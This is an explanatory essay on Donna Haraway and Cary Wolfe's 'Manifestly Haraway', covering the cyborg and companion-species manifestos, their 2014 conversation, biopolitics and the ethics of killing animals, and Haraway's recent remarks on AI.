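# Manifestly Haraway: Donna Haraway and Cary Wolfe on the cyborg, companion species and the Chthulucene

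## The book and the two manifestos it reprints

*Manifestly Haraway* (2016) reprints two manifestos by Donna Haraway and adds a long conversation about them between her and the literary theorist Cary Wolfe. Haraway is an American scholar who trained as a biologist and became a historian of science and a leading feminist theorist of technology. "A Cyborg Manifesto" (1985) is mainly about people and machines, and "The Companion Species Manifesto" (2003) is mainly about people and dogs. In both, Haraway attacks the assumption that human beings are a self-contained kind, separate from the tools they build and the animals they live with, and asks what politics would look like without that assumption.

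### The volume and its makers

The University of Minnesota Press published the book as number 37 in Posthumanities, a series Wolfe edits. Wolfe's introduction (pp. vii–xiii) comes first, then the manifestos (pp. 3–198) and the conversation, "Companions in Conversation" (pp. 199–296), which takes up nearly a third of the volume.

Haraway received a doctorate in biology from Yale in 1972, according to Animal Voices' *when species meet an interview with donna haraway* (2008). The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson supervised it, according to Martha Kenney's introduction to a December 2013 interview with Haraway. In 1980 Haraway moved to the University of California, Santa Cruz, to teach in History of Consciousness, one of the first interdisciplinary graduate programmes in the United States. UC Santa Cruz Library's *Edges and Ecotones* (2007), an oral history, describes the programme's post in feminist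 theory as probably the first of its kind in the country. Wolfe holds a chair in English at Rice University in Texas, according to UC Santa Cruz.

The Brooklyn Rail's *Manifestly Haraway* (2017) recounts that the cyborg essay began in 1983, when the journal *Socialist Review* asked Haraway for a few pages on the future of socialist feminism under Ronald Reagan. Two years later the journal printed some forty pages under the title "Manifesto for Cyborgs: Science, Technology, and Socialist Feminism in the 1980s". Haraway revised the essay for the 1991 collection *Simians, Cyborgs, and Women* and gave it its present name. Prickly Paradigm Press, a small Chicago publisher of pamphlets, published the second manifesto in 2003 with the subtitle *Dogs, People, and Significant Otherness*.

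Haraway updated the references in the notes for the 2016 edition. In a 2018 review of the book, also titled *Manifestly Haraway*, the philosopher Anna Mudde connects this with Haraway's habit of crediting other people's work generously. Haraway did not update the arguments themselves, so "now" in the cyborg essay still means the mid-1980s.

### "A Cyborg Manifesto"

"A Cyborg Manifesto" first appeared in 1985, when Reagan's government was spending heavily on weapons and had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles from space that critics called Star Wars. The American left was losing influence. Many feminists and socialists had come to see advanced technology as belonging to their opponents, and some looked to nature, or to the female body, for a place from which to resist. Haraway shared their alarm about the weapons but thought no such place existed.

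The alternative is the cyborg, short for "cybernetic organism", a word Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined in 1960 for an astronaut whose built-in devices would keep the body working in space. Haraway uses it for any hybrid of machine and organism, and insists that such hybrids belong both to fiction and to ordinary life (p. 5). Medicine, factories and armies all couple bodies to devices. Haraway uses the term "figure" for an image that is also a real thing and that a writer uses to think with. Because the cyborg exists and has a history, an author cannot make it mean just anything.

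Much of that history is military. C3I stands for command, control, communication and intelligence, the doctrine by which armed forces treat soldiers, sensors, weapons and headquarters as parts of one information system. Haraway notes that it was an $84 billion item in the 1984 US defence budget (p. 6). In such a system, a human body is one more component, to connect or replace as the task requires. Haraway calls the cyborg the illegitimate child of militarism and patriarchal capitalism, but jokes that such children are "often exceedingly unfaithful to their origins" (p. 9). The essay's politics depend on the idea that a technology's origin does not settle what people can do with it.

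#### Three boundaries that no longer hold

Haraway's case that "we" are already cyborgs rests on the failure of three distinctions (pp. 10–14).

One is the line between human and animal. Language, tool use, social behaviour and mental life have each served as the mark of the human, but Haraway finds that none of them convincingly separates humans from animals any longer. Two centuries of evolutionary biology have nearly erased the line. She sees the animal rights movement as a clear-sighted recognition of a connection that the life sciences had already established, though opponents considered it an irrational denial of human uniqueness.

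The line between organism and machine has also blurred. Older machines could not start, steer or design themselves, so people could always imagine a human mind, or a ghost, behind them. With self-regulating machines, it is much harder to tell outside design from self-direction. Haraway writes, "Our machines are disturbingly lively, and we ourselves frighteningly inert" (p. 11). Biology has meanwhile moved closer to engineering. A geneticist who treats an organism as a code to read and rewrite is using concepts from communications technology.

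Haraway presents the blurring of physical and non-physical as a special case of the blurring of organism and machine, with the silicon chip as her example. A television set of the 1950s was a piece of furniture, while microelectronic devices are everywhere, almost invisible, and carry signals. They can still be dangerous, since cruise missiles also depend on miniature parts. Their small size makes them hard to see, politically as well as literally, and the people who make them are easy to overlook too.

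Haraway sees both danger and promise in a cyborg world. On one view, it means a final grid of control over the planet, symbolized by the Star Wars missile defense program. On another, it could mean people who are no longer afraid of their kinship with animals and machines. Haraway asks readers to hold both views at once because each shows something that cannot be seen from the other (pp. 14–15). She rules out a return to an innocent state of nature from before humans, animals and machines mixed.

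#### Affinity in place of identity

Haraway then applies this argument to feminism itself (pp. 16–20). If there are no firm natural categories, "woman" is not one either: "There is nothing about being 'female' that naturally binds women" (p. 16). Her point concerns political experience as well as biology. White feminists had repeatedly spoken for women in general while leaving most women out. A Black or Chicana woman in the United States found that "women" in practice meant white women, while "Black people" or "Chicanos" meant men.

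Haraway takes her solution from the theorist Chela Sandoval, who had written about the phrase "women of color". The people who use that name are not defined by a shared essence. They deliberately form a coalition based on their common experience of exclusion from other groups. Haraway calls this tie affinity, a relation by choice rather than by blood. Her example is the Livermore Action Group, which protested against the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. Its members included witches, engineers, Christians, mothers and Leninists, who could work together without having to agree on who they were.

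Haraway makes the same point against her allies. She argues that socialist feminists had looked for women's unity in their labour, while the legal theorist Catharine MacKinnon had looked for it in men's sexual domination of women. In both cases, a single explanation leaves no room for differences among women. Mudde observes that this challenged readers on the left who had expected Haraway to support them.

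Haraway warns against an all-embracing "we" but also declares that "we are all chimeras" and therefore cyborgs (p. 7), a tension she does not entirely resolve. The most charitable reading is that being a cyborg is a condition and not an identity. A missile engineer and a woman who solders circuit boards are both part of the same systems, but on such different terms that the shared condition gives them no shared interest, and they would still have to build any alliance.

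#### The homework economy

The essay's economic section (pp. 38–45) explains those different terms. Haraway borrows the phrase "homework economy" from Richard Gordon, who studied the workforce of Silicon Valley. The phrase covers electronics assembly that people do at home, but it mainly refers to a wider change in which jobs of all kinds take on features that employers used to reserve for women's jobs. These feminised jobs are insecure and badly paid, their hours spill over into the rest of life, and employers can easily dismiss workers and call them back. Men increasingly hold such jobs too.

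Haraway's example is the people who make the chips, whose hardships contrast with the near weightlessness of the devices described earlier. Electronics companies with factories in poorer countries preferred to hire young women, whose wages often became their families' main cash income. In Silicon Valley, women whose jobs depended on electronics juggled childcare far from their relatives and faced loneliness and serious poverty as they aged.

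Haraway argues that new technology makes the homework economy possible but does not cause it. Communications networks let a company scatter its operations across the world and still control them. Why it does so, and who suffers as a result, depends on capital, race, the weakening of unions and the shrinking of the welfare state. Haraway therefore wants feminists to learn how these systems work and fight over how they are built, rather than destroy them, and she points to organising drives among office workers. The essay's last line, "I would rather be a cyborg than a goddess" (p. 68), reflects this position, since the goddess was the emblem of those feminists who sought strength in an untouched nature.

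### "The Companion Species Manifesto"

The second manifesto opens with Haraway's Australian shepherd, Cayenne Pepper, licking her. Haraway supposes that the saliva has carried viruses between them and left traces in the cells of both. The dog has a microchip under the skin of her neck and a written pedigree going back twenty generations, while Haraway has a California driver's licence and does not know the names of her great-grandparents.

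Haraway calls the exchange of cells "a sure case of what the biologist Lynn Margulis calls symbiogenesis" (p. 93). Symbiogenesis is the origin of new forms of life through the lasting merger of different organisms. The standard example is the mitochondrion, the part of a cell that supplies its energy, which descends from a free-living bacterium that began living inside another cell. A dog's lick is not a merger of this kind, and the sentence is at least half playful. Her serious point is that bodies are already the products of such mixing, so a person was not sealed off from other organisms before living with a dog.

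Haraway says she turned from cyborgs to dogs because cyborgs, which she had put to feminist work in the Reagan years, "could no longer do the work of a proper herding dog" by the end of the century. She wanted a figure that would cover more of the questions she cared about, including evolution, breeding, love and obligation. Dogs are figures in the same sense as cyborgs, but she warns against treating them as illustrations and says they are here "to live with", not just to think with.

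Companion species are beings of different kinds that shape one another by living together. The term is wider than "companion animal", the polite American name for a pet. Haraway includes rice, bees, tulips and gut bacteria. The relationship always involves at least two partners, and neither exists in finished form before it. Haraway later took up the word sympoiesis, "making-with", for the general view that no living system makes itself alone. Mudde finds the same idea in the 2003 text.

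#### Who domesticated whom

The argument relies mainly on co-evolution. Haraway prefers accounts of domestication in which some wolves began the process by scavenging at the edges of human settlements. The animals that could tolerate people at close range ate better and left more young, and humans began breeding them deliberately much later. In the more familiar story, a clever man turns a wolf pup into a dog, which becomes another human invention. Haraway links this story with people she calls "humanist technophiliacs", for whom man keeps making himself by making his tools (p. 119).

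Biologists commonly speak of co-evolution when two species adapt physically to each other, as flowers and their pollinating insects do. Haraway uses the word more broadly, arguing that it is a mistake to treat the changes in dogs as biology and the changes in people as culture. Dogs helped herding societies come about, and human immune systems show traces of diseases shared with animals. She uses the single word "natureculture" because, in her view, nobody can separate nature from culture. A drawback of her broader usage is that it is harder to test whether dogs altered human society than whether a flower and a bee have adapted to each other. But if an animal's help with herding changed which people survived and where they lived, it is hard to say why that should not count as co-evolution.

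Haraway illustrates the claim with breed histories. Australian shepherds are largely a product of the American West, and she traces them to the California gold rush, when miners wanted mutton and traders brought in sheep from several directions, on land from which settlers were driving Native peoples. A person who enjoys such a dog also inherits that history. Companion species "cannot afford evolutionary, personal, or historical amnesia", Haraway writes (p. 173).

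#### What "species" means

Haraway wants to keep several senses of the word "species". In biology, a species is an evolving population, and there is an old dispute over whether such units exist in nature or only in classifications. In philosophy, it is a logical kind marked off by its differences, an idea that goes back to Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas. Because Haraway grew up Catholic, the word also recalls the doctrine that Christ is really present in the Eucharist under both species, bread and wine (p. 107). The last sense is "specie", or coined money, which Haraway connects with Marx, Freud and the trade in pedigree dogs.

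Using several senses of "species" at once keeps the word from becoming a neutral label, though it can look like punning. A purebred puppy for sale, for example, belongs to a population with a breeding history, has a place in a system of classification, and has a price. The Catholic sense brings in Haraway's refusal, throughout her work, to treat signs and flesh as separate.

#### Agility training

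Agility is a sport in which a dog runs a course of jumps, tunnels and poles against the clock while a human runs alongside and directs it by voice, gesture and position. Handler and dog train together for years. Haraway competed with her dog Cayenne, and the manifesto draws on the experience at length.

The sport suits the argument because neither partner can do it alone. The dog clears the obstacles but relies on the handler to know their order. A badly timed turn of the shoulder sends the dog to the wrong jump, so the handler has to learn to give signals the dog can read. Haraway describes the aim as "a joint dance of being that breeds respect and response".

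The partners are still unequal, because the human chose the sport and sets the training. Haraway accepts that inequality, and takes from the dog trainer and philosopher Vicki Hearne the idea that training gives each side claims on the other. A person who asks a dog to work owes it attention, honesty and the chance to become good at something. Haraway distrusts talk of "unconditional love" from dogs, which she thinks burdens the animal with a human fantasy and excuses the owner from finding out who the dog is.

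#### Junior siblings

In 2003 Haraway keeps the cyborg but gives it a smaller place. Cyborgs are now "junior siblings" within companion species, which she pictures as a far larger, queer family (p. 103). A hybrid of organism and machine is one way in which unlike things make each other what they are, and there are many older ways. The microchip in Cayenne's neck makes the dog a cyborg as well as a companion species.

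The move from the cyborg to the dog still changes the questions. People have obligations to a dog that they don't have to a silicon chip, because a dog can be hurt, bored or badly bred. They also decide whether it reproduces and often when it dies, which brings the second manifesto close to biopolitics, the politics of managing life. The tone changes too. In *Manifestly Haraway*, a review written as a dialogue, Milroy and O'Reilly (2017) contrast the bravado of the first manifesto with the intimacy of the second, and cite Haraway's later remark that the cyborg essay came more from rage than from love (p. 219).

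### The conversation of May 2014

That remark comes from the talks with Wolfe, which took place on 11–13 May 2014. Ravindranathan, in *This thick and fibrous now*, correctly places them at Haraway's home in Santa Cruz. Milroy and O’Reilly place them at a conference, "Anthropocene: Arts of Living on a Damaged Planet", which had met in the same town the week before. The mistake is understandable, since Haraway came to the talks with the conference's themes on her mind and already had her own alternative to the word "Anthropocene", the Chthulucene. She and Wolfe were friends and talked without an audience, and the transcript appeared in print almost two years later.

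## What Haraway says about the cyborg thirty years on

### Why she wrote the essay

Wolfe and Haraway begin with how Haraway came to write "A Cyborg Manifesto" (pp. 202–207). She described the *Socialist Review* commission more fully in *A Giant Bumptious Litter* (2019), an interview for the technology magazine Logic. The editor Jeff Escoffier asked five people for no more than five pages each, and also asked Haraway to represent the journal at a conference of Old and New Left groups in Yugoslavia. She took along a paper on reproductive biotechnology. The few women delegates soon found one another, allied themselves with the women staff looking after everybody, and put their papers aside to make pronouncements on feminism. Back in Santa Cruz, Haraway wrote the manifesto, the first paper she composed on a computer screen.

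The commission explains the topic, but Haraway's own history does more to explain the cyborg. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the US government put money into science teaching, which helped Haraway, then a Catholic schoolgirl in Denver, towards a doctorate in biology. Her first teaching job, in the early 1970s, was in Honolulu, near the headquarters of American forces in the Pacific. In Laura Flanders & Friends' *Donna Haraway on Cyborgs, “Oddkin” & Resisting the Monoculture of the Mind* (2026), a television interview released that January, she recalls encountering digital warfare there, in the form of the Vietnam War's "electronic battlefield". Sensors scattered over the jungle fed computers that helped choose targets for bombers. Her students were taking degrees in subjects such as fashion design and tourism management. The general science department expected her to show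 them how reason does away with the illusions of religion and politics, but with that war in progress she could not teach science that way.

She then moved to Johns Hopkins in Baltimore, another university heavily involved in military research. The person handling her personnel case told her to white out two Marxist feminist papers from her CV. Hopkins fired her in the same week that Santa Cruz hired her, she told Logic, "and for exactly the same papers". By then Chela Sandoval and other women of colour were telling white feminists who was left out of their "we", and Haraway says that criticism was one of the things she had to answer in the essay.

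Haraway tells Wolfe, "I was formed as a person out of all these things" (p. 205). The remark helps explain why the cyborg of 1985 has such compromised origins. Haraway could not denounce Cold War science from the outside, because it had paid for her schooling and she loved biology.

### Two readings she rejects

Readers disagreed about the essay from the start, and Haraway rejects both of the usual interpretations (p. 211), that she is hostile to science and technology and that she embraces them uncritically. She says her cyborg rejected the hostility but also "refused to be a blissed-out technobunny", her name for an enthusiast who greets every new device as a liberation. Some critics thought she was such an enthusiast. The Brooklyn Rail quotes Suhail Malik, who complained in 2001 of a "vague optimism in which all transgressions of boundaries are welcomed".

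In the 2026 interview, Haraway says that people who want to go back to nature are retelling the story of Eden, and that people who expect technology to lift them out of history are retelling the Apocalypse. She treats the two positions as versions of one mistake and calls both barely secularised religious doctrines. She compares technology to pencils, weaving and cooking equipment, which people need to learn to use well.

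She also objects when readers do the same thing to other feminists. Shulamith Firestone proposed in 1970 that artificial wombs could free women from childbearing, and readers have often presented Haraway as the sober alternative to her. Haraway told Logic that these readers reduce Firestone to a single technological proposal and forget her broad critique of the conditions in which women become mothers.

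### The trouble with irony

Haraway opened the 1985 essay by calling it an "ironic political myth". She used "irony" to mean living with "contradictions that do not resolve into larger wholes" (p. 5). A feminist biologist educated with arms-race money is in that position, and cannot get out of it by choosing a side.

Irony also has a lighter sense, in which speakers do not quite mean what they say. Wolfe points out that the irony let readers borrow the cyborg without the feminism, the Marxism and the biology (p. 208). For example, Meghan O'Gieblyn's essay *Donna Haraway's Utopian Promise* (The Yale Review, July 2026) mentions cultural critics for whom the cyborg symbolizes self-authorship and "girl bossery", and a writer who sees it embodied in Beyoncé.

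Haraway replies that she would probably not use the word "irony" now (p. 209). Mudde reports that Haraway finds the word too loaded. She thinks language already contains what she wanted from it: "You simply can't say what you mean – that's not how language works." In her view, every sentence undercuts the speaker's wish to identify and control things.

This answer to Wolfe is incomplete. If all language misses its mark, the cyborg essay does so no more than any other text, and a reader can still take the image and drop the politics. The answer also needs Haraway's account of why a figure and its history belong together.

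### Material semiotics

Haraway's account is material semiotics, the view that signs and physical things cannot be separated. She traces it to her Catholic childhood (pp. 265–270). Many of her colleagues in History of Consciousness followed the French critic Roland Barthes. In that tradition a sign has two parts, a signifier (the sound "dog") and a signified (the idea of a dog), and only convention joins them. Haraway told Logic magazine that she found this approach alienating and "profoundly Protestant". Catholics believe the bread of the Eucharist is more than a symbol. Haraway kept this way of thinking but not the doctrine, and she describes her work as dripping with "secularized sacramentalism".

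She tells Wolfe that this upbringing made her suspicious of "the various purifications and sortings of the world" (pp. 268–269), such as the separation of mind from body or signifier from signified. Ravindranathan also names a secular forerunner, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who counted smoke as a sign of fire because the fire physically produces it. Haraway shares the outlook with the Belgian philosopher Isabelle Stengers and the French sociologist of science Bruno Latour. The conversation includes a joke about a Catholic takeover by way of Paris, Brussels and Santa Cruz.

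The labels are rough, since Luther also held that Christ's body was really present in the bread, and plenty of secular linguists accept the arbitrary sign without any theology. But her claim about signs does not depend on the labels, and an example from the uncut version of the 2026 interview makes the claim easier to judge. She tells Laura Flanders & Friends that European science in the industrial age described the organism as a system of work, with energy going in and coming out and subsystems for moving, digesting and reproducing. From the Bell telephone research of the 1930s onwards, and much more after the Second World War, scientists came to describe it as an information system. She accepts that this is a metaphor, but it is also more than that, because people then operate on bodies, and on each other, in those terms.

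On this view, the cyborg's history is part of what it is. Someone can still put a cyborg on a T-shirt and forget about missile guidance, but they have then misunderstood what a cyborg is, which is worse than missing the author's tone. This answers Wolfe better than Haraway's remarks on language do, although it gives readers a reason to keep the politics without ensuring that they will.

Biologists have often suspected that such talk reduces facts to words. Haraway told Logic about a conference in Brazil where Stephen Glickman, a biologist who studied hyenas, took her and Latour aside and kindly asked whether they believed in reality. The question shocked her because it made reality a matter of personal belief. She thinks people should ask whether things hold up when tested. She dislikes being asked whether she "believes in" evolution for the same reason.

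### The negative way

Haraway takes a second practice, the negative way, from theology (pp. 276–281). Its followers say what God is not, for instance that God is not a body or in time, because any positive name would reduce God to something a human mind can grasp. This is close to her remark that nobody can say quite what they mean, and it suits a feminist who had seen the name "woman" leave out most women.

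Wolfe worries about where the practice leads. Theologians traditionally used it to strip away everything bodily and particular until they reached something with no body, which seems the wrong direction for a writer who has just been defending flesh.

Haraway replies that she applies the negative way to mortal creatures. In her view, their names do not fully describe them, and there is no higher being behind them.

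This deals with the worry about flesh but leaves open why no name is adequate for a dog. Theologians could explain why no name was adequate for God, since they took God to be infinite, but a dog is finite. Haraway's biology offers a possible reason. In the uncut 2026 interview, she says that no organism is ever finished. Each is a holobiont, a partial union of many living things, such as an animal and its microbes, that keep changing one another. If so, a name falls short partly because the creature is still being formed.

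Haraway told Logic magazine that when she joins scientists in defending science, she mostly keeps quiet about her theory of signs and talks, as they do, of representing the world. She asks whether this is bad faith and answers, "Not exactly." She calls it crafting a "good-enough idiom" so that people in the same room can work together.

### From the cyborg to the dog

Material semiotics applies to cyborgs as well as dogs, so it does not explain why Haraway turned from one to the other. Wolfe suggests that by 2003 the cyborg was "not queer enough" for what she wanted to do. Haraway agrees, and adds that it was "not intimate enough" either (pp. 254–255). "Queer" can hardly refer only to gender here, since she had already placed the cyborg in a world beyond gender. It also covers attachments that are not based on blood, marriage or reproduction, such as living with a dog.

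The partners in a cyborg and in companion species also come together differently (p. 221). The cyborg belongs to cybernetics, where a coupling joins parts through signals, as when a pilot and an aircraft's controls keep correcting for each other. The pilot can leave the aircraft afterwards. Companion species are modelled on symbiogenesis, in which partners may become unable to separate. Mitochondria, for example, can no longer live outside the cells that house them. A dog and its handler fall somewhere in between, because they can part, but years of training together change them both.

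Haraway and Wolfe find a link between the two texts in the microchip under Cayenne's skin (p. 222). The chip holds an identity number that a scanner can read, and the number connects the dog to a database and an owner. The chip is therefore command-and-control technology within a relationship that Haraway describes as love.

Haraway has not discarded the cyborg. In 2014 she still used it as a reminder to include machines when thinking about who and what lives together (p. 262). Five years later, when *Logic* magazine asked whether it was still a useful figure, she was less sure. She called it "rather klutzy", like a pacemaker or the *Star Wars* robot R2-D2, and doubted that it captured the way digital technology now runs through people's bodies. She said that cyborgs were "still in the litter", but that the litter needed to be bigger.

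### Whether the critique survived

Some readers asked Haraway why she had dropped her feminist, antiracist and socialist critique when she turned to dogs. "Well, it's not dropped," she tells Wolfe. "It's at least as acute, but it's produced very differently" (p. 219). Her contrast between rage and love comes from the same answer.

Chloe Wyma, who reviewed the book for The Brooklyn Rail in March 2017, suspects that its rage makes the cyborg essay the more urgent of the two. Writing in the months after Donald Trump's election, Wyma heard Reagan's 1980 slogan, "Let's Make America Great Again", in Trump's. Haraway's account of insecure work, attacks on organised labour and the fading line between work and play seemed to describe the present. Wyma also thinks the cyborg's glamour has eclipsed those politics, which echoes Wolfe's complaint about irony. Wyma found the dog manifesto deeply earnest,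 but admits to being impervious to dogs.

Ravindranathan disputes that Haraway mellowed in moving from rage to love, and thinks the opposite more likely. In Ravindranathan's reading, Haraway knew that a warm book about a pet would look less radical to angry readers, and intended the provocation. The sociologist Latimer (2016), in *Joanna Latimer on 'Manifestly Haraway'*, values Haraway's work for being constructive and "not simply critical". Haraway similarly told Logic that critique is necessary, but that people who do nothing else will not find out what might still be possible.

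The 2003 dog manifesto supports Haraway on race and feminism. She ties the Australian shepherd to the seizure of Native land and presents writing about dogs as "a branch of feminist theory" (p. 95). But Wyma has the better case on labour. The cyborg essay describes in detail who assembles the chips, on what terms, and who is trying to organise these workers. The dog manifesto has no such account of the people who work in the pet trade, although Haraway knows that pedigree dogs are commodities. So the socialist part of her critique did become less detailed, whatever her mood when she wrote it.

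Haraway herself does not seem to have lost her anger. In the 2026 interview, she calls authoritarianism, which divides the world into friend and enemy, the most dangerous story in circulation. She had been training as a legal observer and watching for immigration agents in her town.

### The cyborg and artificial intelligence

In the same interview, Laura Flanders asked what a new cyborg manifesto would contain. Haraway said it would have to deal with "the Open AI world", which did not exist in 1985, and that she would write about "monocultures of the mind". She means that thought is being flattened into something purely instrumental, in which people learn to repeat themselves. She takes the idea of skill turning into obedience from Hannah Arendt, the political theorist who wrote about the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann. Her main example is the Trump administration's replacement of professionals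 with functionaries. Thinking, by contrast, trains the mind "to go visiting". When Flanders brought up algorithms, Haraway added that companies mine databases to build a world other than the one people need.

Haraway's view of the technology is mixed, as it was in 1985. She points to the land and energy that data centres consume, and she dislikes robot dogs, which she associates with weapons research. But when Flanders described friends who were either terrified of AI or thrilled by it, Haraway called herself "a both and sort of girl". These brief spoken remarks are not a worked-out position, but they show that she still looks for the danger in who controls a system and what it does to the people inside it.

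O'Gieblyn is more doubtful about the cyborg. O'Gieblyn argues that a body mixing metal and flesh was frightening in the 1980s, and Haraway could use that fear for feminist ends. Generative AI now mixes the human and the artificial so smoothly that nobody sees the join, and the cyborg has "entirely lost its disruptive power". O'Gieblyn proposes the wraith as a better monster, a bodiless double like the ones that deepfakes make of real women. Haraway's economic analysis has aged better. Contractors pay some workers two dollars an hour to label training data, and these workers have little contact with one another, much as one would expect from Haraway's account of the homework economy. A Serbian translation of O'Gieblyn's essay, Peščanik's *Manifest kiborga ili utopijsko obećanje* (2026), appeared in September.

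Deepfakes are a hard case for anyone who celebrates blurred boundaries, because their victims want a clear line between real and fake. O'Gieblyn observes that the feminist response to AI has been mostly regulation, and that this seems to contradict Haraway. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Haraway argued in 1985 for "pleasure in the confusion of boundaries and for responsibility in their construction" (p. 7). People rarely quote the second half of that phrase with the first, but it covers a law against faked pornography, which is a boundary built on purpose.

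O'Gieblyn thinks the lasting importance of Haraway's essay is its effect on the political imagination. Haraway described cyborg politics as a struggle against perfect communication, and O'Gieblyn finds this newly apt when writing tools steer everyone towards the same phrases. O'Gieblyn goes too far in claiming that new stories are antithetical to machine learning because models learn from old material. Human writers do too, and a model can produce things its sources do not contain. The complaint about sameness does not depend on that claim, and it is close to Haraway's own complaint about monocultures. O'Gieblyn also faults Haraway for offering few concrete suggestions about how feminists should use these technologies. Haraway answered "Absolutely no roadmaps" when Flanders asked whether she had one to hand over, so this criticism would not much trouble her.

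## Companion species and the killing of animals

Wolfe places "The Companion Species Manifesto" within biopolitics because owners have so much control over a dog's life and death. He keeps returning to the subject in the conversation.

### Three lines of biopolitics

The French philosopher Michel Foucault gave the term its present meaning in the 1970s. Kings had once held power over life mainly through the right to kill. From the eighteenth century, Foucault argued, European states took a growing interest in keeping people alive. They counted births and deaths, cleaned up cities and tried to steer the birth rate. In Foucault's formula, the old power took life or let live, while the new one makes live and lets die. States went on killing, but a government that claims to foster life needs a reason to kill. Foucault thought racism supplied one by dividing a population into people whose lives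 the state protects and people who supposedly endanger them.

Wolfe and Haraway discuss several ways of taking this further (pp. 262–264). The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben again makes the sovereign's decision central. For him, the sovereign strips some people of legal protection, leaving them with only "bare life", and anyone may then kill them without committing murder.

Wolfe prefers a different reading of Foucault, set out in *Before the Law* (2013). As Ravindranathan explains it, Agamben treats bodies as abject from the start, whereas Foucault thinks they can resist, because power needs something with a degree of freedom to act on. Wolfe extends this to animals. If such power acts on flesh rather than on legal persons, it also acts on a pig in a factory farm, and theorists who leave animals out have missed much of what it does.

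Haraway came to biopolitics from feminism and biology. In a note to the cyborg essay, she had declared the age of "medicalization and normalization" over (p. 69), but in 2014 she accepts Wolfe's suggestion that she practises a kind of affirmative biopolitics, which goes beyond criticising power over life. It is rooted in a feminism that was never afraid of "an affirmative sense of mortal connection with other forms of life" (pp. 264–265). Biology gives her a further reason to distrust talk of defending a pure body or nation against intruders, because bodies, she says, are ecosystems and "you literally can't sterilize" (pp. 248–250).

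Wolfe warns that attempts to work out an affirmative biopolitics, such as that of Roberto Esposito, another Italian philosopher, tend to end in praise of "Life" without limit (p. 226). If every living thing has the same claim, the theory is no help when claims conflict. For example, it would give a doctor no grounds for saving a patient with tuberculosis rather than the bacteria in the patient's lungs.

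Haraway's answer starts from mortality (pp. 227–228). Living things feed on one another and die, so nobody can be in favour of all of them at once. She rejects a "pro-Life" position, a phrase used in the United States by opponents of abortion. There too, an abstract Life can obscure particular lives, such as the pregnant woman's. Haraway had already drawn the uncomfortable conclusion in *When Species Meet* (2008), where she doubts that people can "nurture living until we get better at facing killing" (p. 81).

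### "Thou shalt not make killable"

Her rule for facing it is "Thou shalt not make killable" (p. 233). People make a being killable by placing it in a category whose members they may kill without the killing counting as a wrong or a loss. The rule first appeared in *When Species Meet* (p. 80), and she acknowledges a debt to the French philosopher Jacques Derrida (p. 271).

Derrida argued that Western philosophy draws a single line between the Human and the Animal, a category that takes in every other creature from the chimpanzee to the clam. In this tradition, humans respond while animals merely react, as machines do, so only a human can be murdered. It treats the death of any other creature as a calculation that weighs animal pain against human good. Derrida called grouping all other creatures together "a crime of the first order against the animals". Haraway adds that people can also end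 up on the animal side of this line, and that making human beings merely killable is the definition of genocide.

Haraway thinks that extending "Thou shalt not kill" to animals would repeat the mistake of sorting beings into those who may be killed and those who may not. It would also tempt people to imagine that they live outside killing altogether, which in her view nobody does. She says vegans come as close as anyone to living that way, but that giving up all animal products would either wipe out most domestic animals or leave them as "curated heritage collections" (p. 80).

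Vegan feminists have objected to this for years, and Castelló's *With Haraway and Beyond* (2024) collects their replies. Matthew Calarco thinks that anyone who can picture farm animals only as museum pieces lacks imagination. Stephanie Jenkins points out that the deaths a vegan causes differ in degree, kind and intent from those an omnivore causes. Jenkins has the stronger argument. Even if no one can live without causing deaths, it does not follow that the number is unimportant, or that killing by accident is the same as killing for food. Haraway concedes that veganism can be a powerful feminist position but denies that it is compulsory.

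### Rats, cats and ground-nesting birds

In the conversation, Haraway tests the rule on the case of an island where birds nest on the ground (pp. 234–236). Rats and cats, which people brought there, eat the eggs and chicks. Conservationists kill the rats and cats so that the birds can survive, and Haraway supports them. She objects to the term "invasive species" when it hides what is going on. The rats and cats have done nothing wrong by any standard that applies to them, and she wants the people who kill them to call it killing. Milroy and O’Reilly also read Haraway as accepting culling but refusing to feel innocent about it.

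Haraway had been less particular about such words before. In *When Species Meet* she quotes a letter from Michael Hadfield, a zoologist in Hawaii who kept endangered tree snails in climate-controlled chambers to save them from "the aliens that are eating them up in the mountains", meaning introduced rats and predatory snails (p. 91). She admired his care for the snails and did not object to the word "aliens".

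The island cull closely fits Foucault's description of biopolitics, because the conservationists protect one population by killing another that endangers it. Haraway takes part in that kind of politics here and asks only that people give up its usual excuse.

The choice of words makes no difference to the rat, so if the rule forbids anything, it has to do so before anyone puts down the poison. Haraway's discussion of laboratories shows how it might. In 2008 she asked experimenters to make sure that the suffering they cause is "minimal, necessary, and consequential" (p. 82), and to stop the work if they cannot assure all three. She also wanted laboratories to hire animal trainers and to give even rats and mice something interesting to learn. Staff would have to pass a test in the behaviour of the species they handle, and everyone would accept slower results and higher costs.

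A team that has only classed the island's rats as invasive has not yet shown that the birds need the cull or that the cull will work. It also has not looked for a quicker way to kill the rats than the usual anticoagulant poisons, which take days. Under Haraway's conditions, the team may not go ahead with the cull unless it can show these things, and even then it has a duty to keep the next ship from landing more rats. The rule therefore has some content, but nearly all of it comes from the conditions, since an agency could meet every one of them while still writing "invasive species" on its forms, or use Haraway's honest language and still poison carelessly.

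Dinesh Wadiwel, whose argument Castelló adopts, would not be satisfied by the conditions either. Wadiwel holds that humans first claim the right to decide over animals' lives and only then turn to ethics, so a ban on "unnecessary suffering" leaves that right intact. Humans decide what is necessary, and animals cannot contest the decision. This is a serious objection to Haraway's laboratories, where people could do without many of the experiments. It is weaker on the island, because people who leave the rats alone have also made a decision, and birds die as a result.

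Castelló also accuses Haraway of neglecting her own standard of response. In PigeonBlog, a project by the artist Beatriz da Costa, racing pigeons carried small backpacks with a pollution sensor and a GPS unit. Haraway praised it in *Staying with the Trouble* (2016) as a collaboration between species. A photograph in the book shows people gripping the birds, and Castelló complains that Haraway never asks whether the pigeons were afraid or wanted to take part, which is a strange omission given her insistence that animals respond.

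### Whether the same goes for humans

Wolfe asks whether Haraway would say the same of humans (p. 237). The question is fair, since humans are the most destructive newcomers by the standard used to condemn the island's rats.

Haraway resists the idea that humanity is a destructive species. She says the damage to the earth comes from "a situated complex historical web of actions" that could have gone otherwise, and is not an "act of human nature" (pp. 237–238). This is also one of her objections to the word "Anthropocene". Her argument works against treating humanity as a pest. If particular empires and industries did the damage, then being human is not an offence, and the remedy is to change or abolish those empires and industries.

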